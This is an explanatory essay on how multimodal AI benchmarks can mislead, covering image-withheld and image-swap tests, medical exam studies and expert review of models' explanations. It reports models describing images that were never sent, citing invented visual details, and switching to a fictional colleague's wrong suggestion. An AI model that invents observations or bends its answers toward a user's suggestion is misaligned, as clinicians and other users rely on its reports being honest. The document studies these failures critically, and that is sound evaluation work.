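Even a benchmark with fresh questions, correct answers and many prompts may lack construct validity, meaning that it leaves out part of the ability it is named after or rewards something else. In an example from Li, Chen and colleagues, earlier models often labelled a banana yellow whatever colour it was in the picture, because most bananas in their training data were yellow. These models would have got full marks on a colour recognition test with only yellow bananas.

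Questions in MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding) require several abilities at once. A model might get a chemistry question wrong because it misread the diagram, did not know the reaction or made a mistake in its reasoning. To separate these causes, Yue and colleagues asked models to copy out the text of the photographed questions. InternVL2-Llama3-76B and LLaVA-OneVision-72B both did so with about 88% accuracy by the team's measure, but scored 38.0% and 24.0% on the questions. The ability to read text therefore cannot explain the gap in their scores. The team also classified 60 of GPT-4o's mistakes on the photographed questions and attributed 46% to faulty reasoning.

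MMMU-Pro appears to measure reasoning and subject knowledge as well as vision. Its scores are therefore useful to someone choosing a model to tutor engineering students. The same scores could mislead a company that wants a model to read gas meters, which takes accurate vision and hardly any college chemistry.

Another way to check construct validity is to compare scores with performance outside the benchmark. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's own capabilities index, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. The tasks were not specifically visual, but the result illustrates that an index can rank models correctly without showing whether even the best one is good enough for a job.

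Li, Chen and colleagues also argue that most multimodal benchmarks test isolated tasks, such as recognising an object or answering a short question about a picture. They write that success on these "reveals little about whether a model truly integrates information across modalities", meaning text, images, sound and video. For instance, many video benchmarks leave out the sound.

Suppose the traveller at the bus stop sends a photograph of the timetable and a recording of an announcement that buses are running to the Sunday schedule today. The model has to take the day from the recording and the time from the photograph. If it interprets 90% of such recordings and 90% of such timetables correctly, and the errors are independent, it should get about 81% of the combined questions right. A score of 55% would suggest that it has trouble combining the two, which separate tests of listening and reading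 could not reveal.

The argument is persuasive for sound and video but too sweeping for pictures with text. MMMU-Pro's questions require a model to combine the two, at least where its builders succeeded in removing those that text alone can answer. Li, Chen and colleagues also present no experiment of their own, but other researchers have started to test the claim. *MIBench* (2026) pairs images with texts of varying relevance and reports that most models were weak at combining the two. *MMOU* (2026) tests joint reasoning over sound and pictures in long videos. The 893 questions in the *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) combine up to three kinds of input or output, but the models so rarely returned the requested kinds of output that the researchers had little to grade.

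### One model, two scores

A score also depends on the harness, the software that passes each task to the model and carries out its responses. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of interactive puzzles. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that OpenAI used its own harness for this result. With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

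The standard score is better for comparing companies' models, since a developer's own harness may give its model help that competitors did not receive. The score with OpenAI's harness shows what the model can achieve with software that suits it, which matters to customers who can use that software. Listing that score beside another company's standard score would be misleading.

Neither score is good evidence of visual ability unless the evaluator also states how the model received the puzzles. The evaluation software can send a puzzle as a picture or convert it into a grid of numbers, and a model given the numbers does not need to process an image.

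The two harnesses also differ in how much further progress they can measure. A later model could improve on GPT-6 Astra's score by at most 0.1 points with OpenAI's own harness, but by up to 37.3 points with the standard one.

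## Experiments that remove or change the image

An evaluator can test whether a model needs an image to answer a question by removing or changing the image and keeping everything else the same.

If a model still answers 17:42 in an image-withheld test, without the photograph of the bus timetable, it can get the time from somewhere else. In an image-swap test, the evaluator edits the photograph so that the bus leaves at 17:47. The possible replies then have different meanings:

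| Reply to the edited photograph | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 17:47 | The model used the image and read the new time correctly |
| 17:42 | The model relied on something other than the part that changed |
| 17:24 | The model misread the new image, or its answers vary from run to run |

Removing the image and editing it can give different results for the same model. A model that has memorised the timetable will pass without the photograph, but it may still detect the edit when given the altered photograph.

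### An early test with a medical exam

In *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination*, Nakao, Miki and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V each of 108 exam questions twice, once with its images and once without, in separate chats. The model got 73 right with the images (68%) and 78 right without them (72%).

The totals don't show how many individual answers changed. GPT-4V answered 66 questions correctly both ways and 23 incorrectly both ways, but it got seven right only with the images and 12 right only without them. If the images made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 36% of the time. An approximate 95% interval for the effect of the images runs from a loss of 12 percentage points to a gain of 3, so they cannot have helped much overall. Nakao and colleagues reviewed the seven gains and found only two in which GPT-4V had interpreted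 the image correctly and used it as a critical clue. Some of the other changes may have been random, since each question was asked only once per condition.

The researchers concluded that GPT-4V could not effectively interpret medical images. The exam was a poor test of this because 98 of the questions included a written case history, and the model could answer 78% of those correctly from the text alone. The other ten questions had little text and tested image interpretation more directly. The model answered three of them correctly with the images and two without, but ten questions are too few to support any conclusion.

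### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

A model asked about an image it hasn't received should say that the image is missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, tested this with 200 questions about images that were never attached, ten in each of 20 categories. The paper calls a response a mirage when the model answers as if it had seen the image and expresses no doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this over 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added an instruction, common in evaluations, to rely on the visual evidence, most models did it 90% to 100% of the time.

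The invented details could be very specific. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of 98 people.

The exact rates depend on how the team classified replies. GPT-5 judged each reply only on whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Every other reply counted as a mirage, even if it answered in general terms without describing a picture.

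In another experiment, the team asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any images. The model named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, and the diseases included heart attacks and melanoma. Because the prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, the result is most relevant to software that loses an image before it reaches the model, for instance after a failed upload. In ordinary chat apps, the models noticed a missing image more often, but no longer did so when the researchers added the same false statement.

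Describing an image that was not provided is a serious fault in a medical tool. But it does not show that the model reads real images badly, because the experiment did not include any.

### Scores that survive without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four leading models on six benchmarks with and without the images or video. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Mirage scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top.

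This ratio overstates what a model can work out from the text, because guessing also earns points. If a model scores 80% with images on questions with four options, blind guessing alone gives a ratio of 25 / 80, or 31%. The problem is worse with yes-or-no questions, which make up one of the six benchmarks. A model that scores 70% on such questions with images could toss a coin without them and still have a ratio of 71%. A fairer measure subtracts the chance level from both scores:

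share of the above-chance score that survives = (score without images − chance) / (score with images − chance)

The team published enough figures to make this correction for three of the models on MMMU-Pro, which it describes as having four options per question:

| Model | With images | Without images | Simple ratio | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
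| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

The corrected figures are lower but still large, especially for a benchmark whose builders had tried to remove questions that text-only models could answer. The builders used models from 2024 to find those questions, and newer models may know more or have seen the questions in training. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images on two other benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark, which is consistent with having seen the questions in training.

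Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with images and the lowest without them, so a ranking by total score would not show which model depended most on the text. Its results also conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that every model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, it answered 32.1% of questions correctly without images (335 of 1,042) and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. The counts come from a different part of the paper, so they may reflect a separate run.

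The team trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from the public training set of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. The model had 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. On test questions that were not in its training data, it scored higher than every leading multimodal model and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The result shows that the wording of the questions and options contains patterns that point to the right answers, so a hospital could not judge how well a model reads X-rays from a high score alone. Neither the larger models nor the radiologists had trained on 100,000 practice questions. Because the larger models lacked this training and scored lower, the experiment does not show that they used the same patterns.

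Results without images also depend on what the evaluator tells the model. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when the evaluator told it that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without this notice in 23 of 30 subjects and worse in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently when it assumes an image is present. However, the prompt with the notice also asked for a written reason, which may explain some of the difference. Whatever the cause, benchmark builders who ask a model to guess in order to find questions that can be answered from the text alone will probably miss some.

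### Six stress tests on medical questions

Researchers at Microsoft combined several such changes in one study. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, mainly used multiple-choice questions about clinical cases from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. These were GPT-5's results in the first five tests:

| Test | Change | Before | After |
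|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove the images from 743 NEJM questions | 80.89% | 67.56% |
| 1 | Remove the images from 1,141 JAMA questions | 86.59% | 82.91% |
| 2 | Remove the images from 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed need them | 66.28% | 37.71% |
| 3 | Shuffle the options of those 175 questions, without images | 37.71% | 32.00% |
| 4 | Replace all four wrong options with ones from other questions, without images | 37.71% | 20.00% |
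| 5 | Swap the image in 40 NEJM questions so that another option becomes correct | 83.33% | 51.67% |

The result of the first test depends as much on the questions as on GPT-5. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks separately found that most JAMA questions could be answered from the text alone, which explains why the score hardly fell.

The 175 questions in the second test often asked only for the diagnosis and offered five options, so a model without the image should score about 20%. GPT-5 scored 37.71%, almost six standard errors higher. In the fourth test, when the wrong options came from other questions, its score fell to exactly the chance level, so its higher score must have depended on the original set of options. The model may have remembered that set from the internet, where many of the questions are available, or noticed how the options related to each other, since question writers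 tend to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one.

The same replacement raised GPT-5's score from 66.28% to 90.86% when the images were present. Gu and colleagues see this as a possible sign of shallow elimination, but a good doctor would also find it easier to rule out diseases unrelated to the image.

The evidence from shuffling the answer options is weaker. Without images, shuffling lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points (ten questions), and the researchers took this as a sign that the model relied on the position of the answers. With images, shuffling raised its score by 4.6 points (eight questions), which they accepted might be chance. Two other models also lost 4 to 6 points without images, so the effect may be real, but differences of this size need repeated runs.

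Unlike the other models, GPT-4o usually declined to answer when the images were removed, which is what a doctor would want, so it scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions. This was 43 points below its score with images, the largest drop of any model, even though its score with images was one of the lowest. A large drop can therefore mean that a model declines to answer without the image, not that it interprets images well.

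The study's overall "robustness score", an average of penalties from the first five tests, makes these results harder to interpret. The first test penalises a model for scoring lower when the images are removed, while the second penalises it for scoring above chance without them. A model that relied on the images exactly as intended would therefore lose marks on the first test.

### What the swapped images showed

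GPT-5's score fell from 83.33% to 51.67% when the images were changed so that a different answer became correct. The new score is good evidence that GPT-5 often used the image, because a model that ignored the images would have repeated its old answers and scored close to zero. Gu and colleagues instead interpret the fall as brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers.

In the remaining errors, the models either kept the original answer or switched to another wrong one, and the total score does not separate the two. One question originally showed dermatomyositis, a disease of the skin and muscles. When the team substituted a picture of porphyria, four of the five models still answered dermatomyositis. Another question originally showed a Chiari malformation, a defect where the brain meets the spine. When the team substituted a picture of a cerebral aneurysm, all five models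 switched to Paget disease, which matched neither picture, so the new image changed their answers even though they did not recognise what it showed.

The team found the new pictures through an image search, checked them by hand, and acknowledges that some may have been harder to interpret than the originals. Testing clinicians on the altered questions would have shown how much of the fall in performance came from harder pictures. Reporting separately how often the models gave the original answer, the new correct answer or some other answer would have shown how often they failed to respond to the change.

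### The audit of reasoning

In the sixth test, Gu and colleagues asked models to reason step by step on about 100 questions from NEJM and a radiology benchmark. This lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. The researchers also read the explanations. Some cited features that were not in the image to support a correct answer, and others were long arguments based on an early misreading. In others, the steps looked orderly but did not lead to the answer.

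The researchers do not report how common these faults were, so the audit has the same limits as any collection of chosen examples. It shows that models can be right for bad reasons, but measuring how often this happens would require a review of every explanation in a sample, preferably by clinicians. In some of the published cases, the researchers asked GPT-5 for its reasons only after it had answered, so its explanation may have little to do with how it chose the answer.

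### Can a model answer without the image and still use it?

A model may use an image even when the question can be answered without it. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested people on 3,000 questions from three benchmarks. For each question, five people saw the image and the options but not the question, and five saw the question and the options but not the image. If most people in both groups answered correctly, the researchers labelled the question redundant.

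Redundant questions, which can be answered from the text alone, cannot show whether a model uses the image. One such question asks for the capital of Wyoming and comes with a map on which Wyoming is highlighted. A model that answers "Cheyenne" without the map may still use the map when it has one. Replacing it with a map of Colorado would not show whether the model does so, because the text still mentions Wyoming and the right answer is still Cheyenne.

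A high score without images is therefore a reason to doubt the benchmark as a test of vision, but it does not prove that the model cannot use images. Asadi and colleagues make the same distinction and write that they do not claim models never use images.

Sorting questions in this way is difficult. Agreement between the annotators in the two restricted conditions was only moderate. Zhang and colleagues' automated method matched the human labels for 61% of the questions, compared with 25% for random labels and 56% for the best earlier method.

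Models can also use some of the visual evidence and neglect the rest. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ASTERISM*, examined 32,688 questions that come with several images. They found that one image was enough to answer 21.2% of them and the text alone was enough for another 3.0%. An ordinary image-withheld test cannot detect reliance on one image, because the model fails when all the images are gone. The researchers therefore turned all the images but one grey and calculated:

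recovery ratio = (score with one image − score with none) / (score with all images − score with none)

If a model scores 40% with no images, 55% with one and 60% with all of them, the ratio is 15 / 20, or 0.75. Unlike the mirage score, this measure subtracts the model's text-only score, including lucky guesses. The median across 23 open models was 0.78 on questions the audit rejected and 0.18 on those it kept. Using unrelated pictures instead of grey ones gave medians of 0.65 and 0.14, so the gap did not depend on how the researchers hid the images.

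On the questions that need several images, 75% to 85% of the wrong answers from three of the models matched an answer the same model gave from a single image. Wrong options picked at random would have matched about half the time. These models seem to use the images but often rely on only one of them.

### Removing questions that text can answer

One way to repair a benchmark is to remove the questions that models can answer without images. For the method they call B-Clean, Asadi and colleagues ran three models without images, discarded every question that at least one of them got right, and tested all three with images on the rest:

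| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

If three models guess independently among four options, at least one of them will be right on 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of the questions. B-Clean would discard that many even from a benchmark in which every question needed its image, so its discards do not show that three quarters of the questions were faulty.

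The method also tends to keep questions whose text suggests a wrong answer, since all three models got them wrong without the image. A model that gives any weight to the text will do badly on these questions even if it uses the image too. This may explain why scores on the cleaned MicroVQA are close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options, and why GPT-5.1's score is below it.

The team reports that rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. On both, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places and scored within 2 points of each other after cleaning. Each of those scores has a standard error of more than 2 points, so the new order may be noise. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first throughout.

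In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used a filter less sensitive to luck. They collected 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks and had five models answer each one eight times without the image. They removed a question if more than half of the answers were right, or more than 80% for yes-or-no questions. This removed 40.7% of the questions. They then removed questions that nearly every model could answer with the image, as well as ambiguous and wrongly marked ones, which left 7,262.

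The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but their order barely changed. The rank correlation between the old and new results was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The original benchmarks apparently overstated the models' abilities by a lot but ranked them about right. The correlation is so high partly because the models varied widely in ability and the new test consists of questions from the old one. Models with similar scores could still change places. For example, GPT-5 dropped from fifth to eighth and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 18th to 22nd.

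The 40.7% figure is far higher than the 3.0% that Cho and colleagues found for text alone. Cho and colleagues studied different benchmarks, all with several images per question, and checked whether the text was enough to settle the answer. Yuan and colleagues' filter also catches questions whose answers the models had memorised or could guess well.

### Benchmarks that do need the image

Researchers can also write new questions instead of filtering old ones. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images from existing benchmarks and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write four new questions about each. They gave the model the original question or smaller questions about the image as a guide for three of these, and only the image for the fourth, which was the hardest.

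When the researchers withheld the images, six open models scored about 1% to 9%. Even on the original questions, the same models scored 5% to 9% without the images and 40% to 69% with them, so their scores on this test depended mostly on the images. The low scores suggest either that the models could not earn many points by picking from a short list of options, or that they often declined to answer. The researchers did not run this check on closed models such as those in the Stanford study, which might have guessed better.

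This work is hard to automate. Human reviewers had to correct 231 of the 540 reference answers (42.8%) for the questions written from the image alone, and 12% to 22% for the other three versions.

*KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026) started with 68,214 questions from Korean exams and discarded every one that any of four multimodal models answered correctly, which left 3,466. This removed questions that the models could answer from the text alone, but also visual questions that were easy for them. Gemini 3 Flash scored 45.1% on the hardest 627 of the remaining questions when given the images.

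About 69% of the KMMMU questions have text inside the image. Withholding such an image removes words and numbers as well as shapes, so a drop in the score would not show whether the model had understood the diagram or only read its labels. An evaluator could test this by typing the labels into the prompt and withholding the rest of the image.

Lee and colleagues also ran the reverse of an image-swap test, keeping the images of 200 questions about Korean laws, institutions and culture but translating the text into English. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 58.0% to 40.0%, and GPT-5's from 42.5% to 29.0%. Changing the text can therefore change a score greatly even when the image stays the same, and no single percentage can separate the image's contribution to a score from the text's.

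### Using the same control in a demonstration

A fluent description is weak evidence that a model used an image. Given no X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a structured report describing clear lungs and a normal-sized heart. With a normal X-ray attached, the same report would have been correct, and a viewer would have had no reason to doubt it. Asking the model for an explanation, as Yang and colleagues did with GPT-4V, does not solve the problem. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual details that models cited when given an image and those they made up without one.

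A detail that is hard to guess is much better evidence that a model used the image than one that is easy to guess, provided that someone checks it against the image. A number plate with three letters and four digits has about 176 million possible combinations, so a model that reads one correctly without having been told the number has almost certainly used the image. A report of "no abnormality" is weaker evidence because it would be right for many X-rays.

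For other tasks, a presenter can show the model's answers with the original image, with no image and with a changed image. In the demonstration with 11 apples, the researchers could have removed two apples from the photograph and asked GPT-4V to count again. When there are only a few possible answers, one correct answer to a changed image can be luck. A model that picks at random among five options will be right about one changed image 20% of the time, but it will be right about three out of three less than 1% of the time.

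The text of the prompt should stay the same when the image is removed, since telling the model that the image is missing can change its answer. The presenter should use the same app or programming interface throughout. They should also choose the changes to the image before seeing any replies, because otherwise they could try ten edits and show only the one that the model happened to detect.

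## Expert review of answers in medical imaging

Changing an image can show whether a model used it, but not whether the model described it correctly. A specialist has to judge that for a medical scan. GPT-4V is useful for comparing methods of evaluation because in 2023 and 2024 researchers collected examples of its medical answers, measured its scores and asked clinicians to read its explanations. OpenAI has since replaced the model, so the results don't describe its current ones, but GPT-4V looked very different depending on how researchers examined it.

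### Radiology reports and case studies

"The Dawn of LMMs", a 2023 Microsoft paper on GPT-4V, includes eight radiology reports written by the model, with comments from medical professionals. GPT-4V correctly diagnosed a partly blocked bowel from an X-ray and a torn meniscus from a knee scan. But it called a wrist X-ray normal despite an obvious fracture, and it placed a lung nodule on the left side instead of the right and made up a measurement for it.

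GPT-4V did find the fracture in another wrist X-ray, but it could have guessed the diagnosis from the prompt, which included the patient's fall on an outstretched hand, a typical cause of such fractures. The professionals' comments are also brief. The report on the blocked bowel lists abdominal pain and distension, symptoms that are not in the printed prompt, but the reviewer noted only that the diagnosis and the type of scan were correct.

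Wu, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Can GPT-4V(ision) Serve Medical Applications?*, assembled a much larger collection, with 266 images from 92 radiology cases across 17 body systems, plus microscope images of 20 kinds of tumour. The collection covers eight kinds of imaging. The radiology cases came from Radiopaedia, a website where radiologists publish cases for study. To avoid images that might have been in GPT-4V's training data, the researchers used only cases published online in 2023. They preferred cases that the website rated more than 90% complete. From scans with many slices, they took those the contributing radiologists had marked as most relevant.

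These rules made the reference diagnoses more trustworthy but the task less like hospital work. Someone had already found the slice with the abnormality, and finding it is a large part of a radiologist's job. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the cases were abnormal, so the collection provides little evidence about false alarms.

GPT-4V usually recognised the type of scan and the part of the body, but it rarely made an accurate diagnosis. It tended to call images normal when it had no patient history, and to infer abnormalities that fitted the history when it had one. The boxes it drew around organs or tumours had an average overlap with the correct region of 0.16, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

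The evaluators marked a statement as definitely wrong only if it contradicted the website's description, and left readers to judge the rest. Few readers can tell whether a report has overlooked a tumour, whereas anyone could look up the name of a bridge, as in the comparison of GPT-4V with Gemini.

### How one model scored both 61% and 30%

The medical journal NEJM publishes an online quiz, the Image Challenge, whose questions each have a medical picture and five possible answers. Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4V on it in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*. In the first version of their study, as summarised by Hu, Qian and colleagues (2024) in *Advancing medical imaging with language models*, the model answered 61% of 936 questions correctly, against 49% for human respondents. GPT-4V scored lower in *Multimodal ChatGPT for Medical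 Applications* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), where it answered 29.9% of 77 pathology questions and 50% of 56 radiology questions correctly.

Chance cannot explain a gap this large, because with 77 questions the standard 95% confidence interval around 29.9% runs from about 20% to 40%. The two tests differed in at least three ways that could explain the gap.

A model's overall score depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. Yan and colleagues selected their pathology questions by hand and sorted them by difficulty. GPT-4V answered 75% of the easy questions correctly, about 15% of the medium ones and 8.3% of the hard ones, and only 20 of the 77 questions were easy. If 80% had been easy and the rest evenly split between medium and hard, its overall score would have been about 62% at the same success rates.

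The tests also gave the model different amounts of text. In a later version of their study, with 945 questions and the newer GPT-4V Turbo, Buckley and colleagues got these results:

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Image and text | 63% |
| Text only | 48% |
| Image only | 37% |
| Neither (random guessing) | 20% |

Longer questions helped the model but not the human respondents. When the text was as uninformative as "What is the diagnosis?", the model did worse than the respondents. Yan's questions came without a patient history, so they are probably better compared with the 37% score than the 63%. The amount of text matters even within the NEJM quiz. Buckley and colleagues cite another team's score of 88.7% on the 348 most recent questions, which tend to have more text than the older ones.

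Relying on text can also make a model's answers worse. Buckley and colleagues took 348 questions that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the image alone and added a wrong suggestion from a fictional colleague. Accuracy fell from 100% to 27%. Some of this fall would have happened anyway, because the researchers had picked only questions the model had answered correctly, and its answers often switched between two options. But it chose the suggested answer 68% of the time, far more often than chance would explain.

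Finally, Yan and colleagues marked strictly, allowing one attempt per question and counting refusals and vague answers as wrong. When asked whether a picture showed atrophy (shrinkage) of the brain, GPT-4V mentioned "potential volume changes" and got no credit. It scored 35.3% on closed-ended pathology questions, below the 50% expected from guessing, as the researchers point out. A model that guessed at random on 70% of such questions and hedged on the rest would be expected to score about 35%, so the result may be due to hedging as much as to a lack of knowledge.

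Leaving out unanswered questions would create the opposite problem by inflating the score. *Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics* reports that a preview version of GPT-4V answered only 76% of the 945 NEJM questions and was more likely to answer the easier ones.

The 49% for human respondents needs similarly careful interpretation, because it comes from votes on the journal's website, not from a test of practising doctors.

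### Right answers with faulty explanations

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4V with nine physicians on 207 recent NEJM quiz questions, with the physicians answering questions in their own specialties. The physicians got 77.8% right without looking anything up and 95.2% when they could use outside resources. GPT-4V got 81.6% right, and its lead over the physicians working from memory was not statistically significant.

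The physicians then read GPT-4V's explanations. The prompt had told the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason step by step to an answer, each in a separate section. With the journal's official explanation for reference, a physician graded each section as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Of the answers that were right, 35.5% had a fault in at least one section, most often in the description of the image:

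| Section of the explanation | Faulty, among right answers | Agreement between two reviewers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | 27.2% | 0.47 |
| Medical knowledge | 8.9% | 0.56 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.4% | 0.70 |

GPT-4V therefore gave a right answer with no reported fault on only about 53% of the questions. The 81.6% score alone does not show this, and the difference matters to a doctor who wants to use the description to check the diagnosis.

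Some faults were more serious than others. In one correct answer, GPT-4V identified malignant syphilis from several pieces of evidence but failed to see that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, had the same cause. In another, it reached the right diagnosis without properly ruling out a similar eye condition. The figure of 35.5% does not show how many of the faults could have harmed a patient. Jin and colleagues also did not grade the physicians' own reasoning, which they leave to future work. Physicians sometimes reach the right answer for a bad reason too, so it is unclear how much worse GPT-4V was.

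Only one physician graded each explanation in the main analysis. To check agreement, the researchers had additional physicians grade the 34 questions in internal medicine. Agreement was lowest for image descriptions, where the physicians had found the most faults. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 if two reviewers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. If there were just two grades and each reviewer accepted three quarters of the descriptions, they would agree on 62.5% of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.47 would mean that they actually agreed on about 80%.

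The number of flaws found may also depend on the reviewer's skill. Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly also tended to find more flaws in GPT-4V's explanations (a rank correlation of 0.92). Weaker reviewers may have missed some flaws, in which case 35.5% is too low. However, some specialties may instead have had easier questions or clearer mistakes.

### What went wrong in the wrong answers

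Explanations of wrong answers also help reviewers find out why a model fails. In *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested the September 2023 version of GPT-4V on 227 image-based questions from exams for American doctors and medical students. It correctly answered 63 of 77 questions from official sample exams (82%), but only 95 of 150 from a commercial question bank (63%).

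For the question bank, a doctor, a nurse and a medical student compared GPT-4V's explanations with ones written by experts, without knowing which was which. When GPT-4V's answer was right, the reviewers had no preference in 61 of 95 cases, preferred the expert's explanation in 19 and preferred GPT-4V's in 15. When its answer was wrong, they preferred the expert's explanation in 47 of 55 cases and never preferred GPT-4V's. The two explanations supported different answers in those 55 cases, so the reviewers were partly judging which diagnosis was right.

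Yang, Yao and colleagues found a misunderstanding of the image in 42 of the 55 wrong answers, a reasoning error in 25 and made-up information in 10, with some answers containing more than one kind of fault. Misunderstanding the image was also the most common fault in Jin's study, but the ranking depends on the cases and on how reviewers count faults. In *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025), two neurologists classified 100 wrong answers about brain imaging by their main fault. They attributed 51% to reasoning, 27% to misreading the image, 13% to reporting findings that were not there and 9% to missing knowledge. If a model misread a scan and then reasoned badly from it, the neurologists would have recorded only one fault, whereas Yang, Yao and colleagues would have counted both.

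One way to test such an explanation is to fix the suspected cause. The question bank included expert-written hints that typically described the image without giving the answer. With these hints, GPT-4V's score rose from 63% to 86%. Elsewhere the paper reports that a short description of the image corrected 22 of the 55 wrong answers, which would raise the score only to 78%. Either result supports the view that the model had major difficulty reading the images, though a good hint also indicates which part of the image matters.

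### Does the explanation match how the model answered?

Even a medically sound explanation may not describe how the model chose its answer. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* therefore does not treat the model's reports of how much it relied on text and images as measurements.

Yang, Yao and colleagues tried a better check on one of their cases, in which the patient's symptoms could have come from either pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. GPT-4V chose lung damage from a clot and cited a characteristic sign on the X-ray. When the researchers removed the X-ray, the model switched to pneumonia. This is reasonable evidence that the X-ray influenced the answer, although a single change could also be random variation.

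Experts are also an imperfect standard, even for the diagnosis. In *Multimodal Performance of GPT-4 in Complex Ophthalmology Cases*, three board-certified ophthalmologists correctly diagnosed 76.6%, 51.1% and 48.9% of the same 47 cases. GPT-4, with images, got 40.4% right. A study with only one of these doctors could have found a gap between human and model as large as 36.2 percentage points or as small as 8.5.

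### Newer models

The best recent models read medical images much better than GPT-4V did, but clinicians still find right answers with wrong descriptions. Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026), in *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, tested models released in November 2025. Two radiologists, who did not know which model had written each response, rated the description of the image from 1 to 5 on 94 questions from the 2025 exam. An average rating of 2.5 or less counted as low:

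| Model | Right answers | Low-rated descriptions | Right answers with a low-rated description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 13 | at least 2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75 | 34 | at least 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 27 | at least 8 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. GPT-5.1 gave 19 wrong answers, so even if all 19 had low-rated descriptions, at least 15 of its 34 low-rated descriptions must have accompanied right answers. Miki and colleagues note that GPT-5.1 received some of its low ratings because it did not describe the images, which a different prompt might have fixed. Across these models and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most common fault was describing a lesion that was not in the image.

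In one question about a pregnant woman with an ovarian cyst, all four models chose the right diagnosis, while two of the five newly qualified radiologists in the study got it wrong. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did not mention a nodule that could have been a sign of cancer, and GPT-5.1 also put the cyst on the wrong side. Gemini 3 Pro described the nodule and explained why it was probably benign.

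Miki and colleagues also ran the questions without images and with images from other questions, because a model can get a high rating without reading the image. Gemini 3 Pro got 83 right with the correct images, 72 with none and 65 with the wrong ones, so it clearly used the images. GPT-5.1 got 75, 73 and 69 in the same three tests. Its score of 80% was similar to GPT-4V's on the NEJM questions, and may depend almost as much on the text.

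Large differences between question sets have also persisted. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 50 images without patient history or answer options. GPT-5 scored 30%, radiology trainees 45% and board-certified radiologists 83%. These scores do not apply to routine scans, because radiologistschose the images for their difficulty. *Performance of multimodal large language models on image‐based surgical anatomy* (Lu, Cheng and Gopalan, 2026) reports another test without supporting text, in which ChatGPT-5.1 answered 75.5% of 208 medical school questions correctly. Almost half of the questions were about tissue under the microscope, so the result suggests considerable progress since GPT-4V's 29.9% in pathology, although the two tests used different questions.

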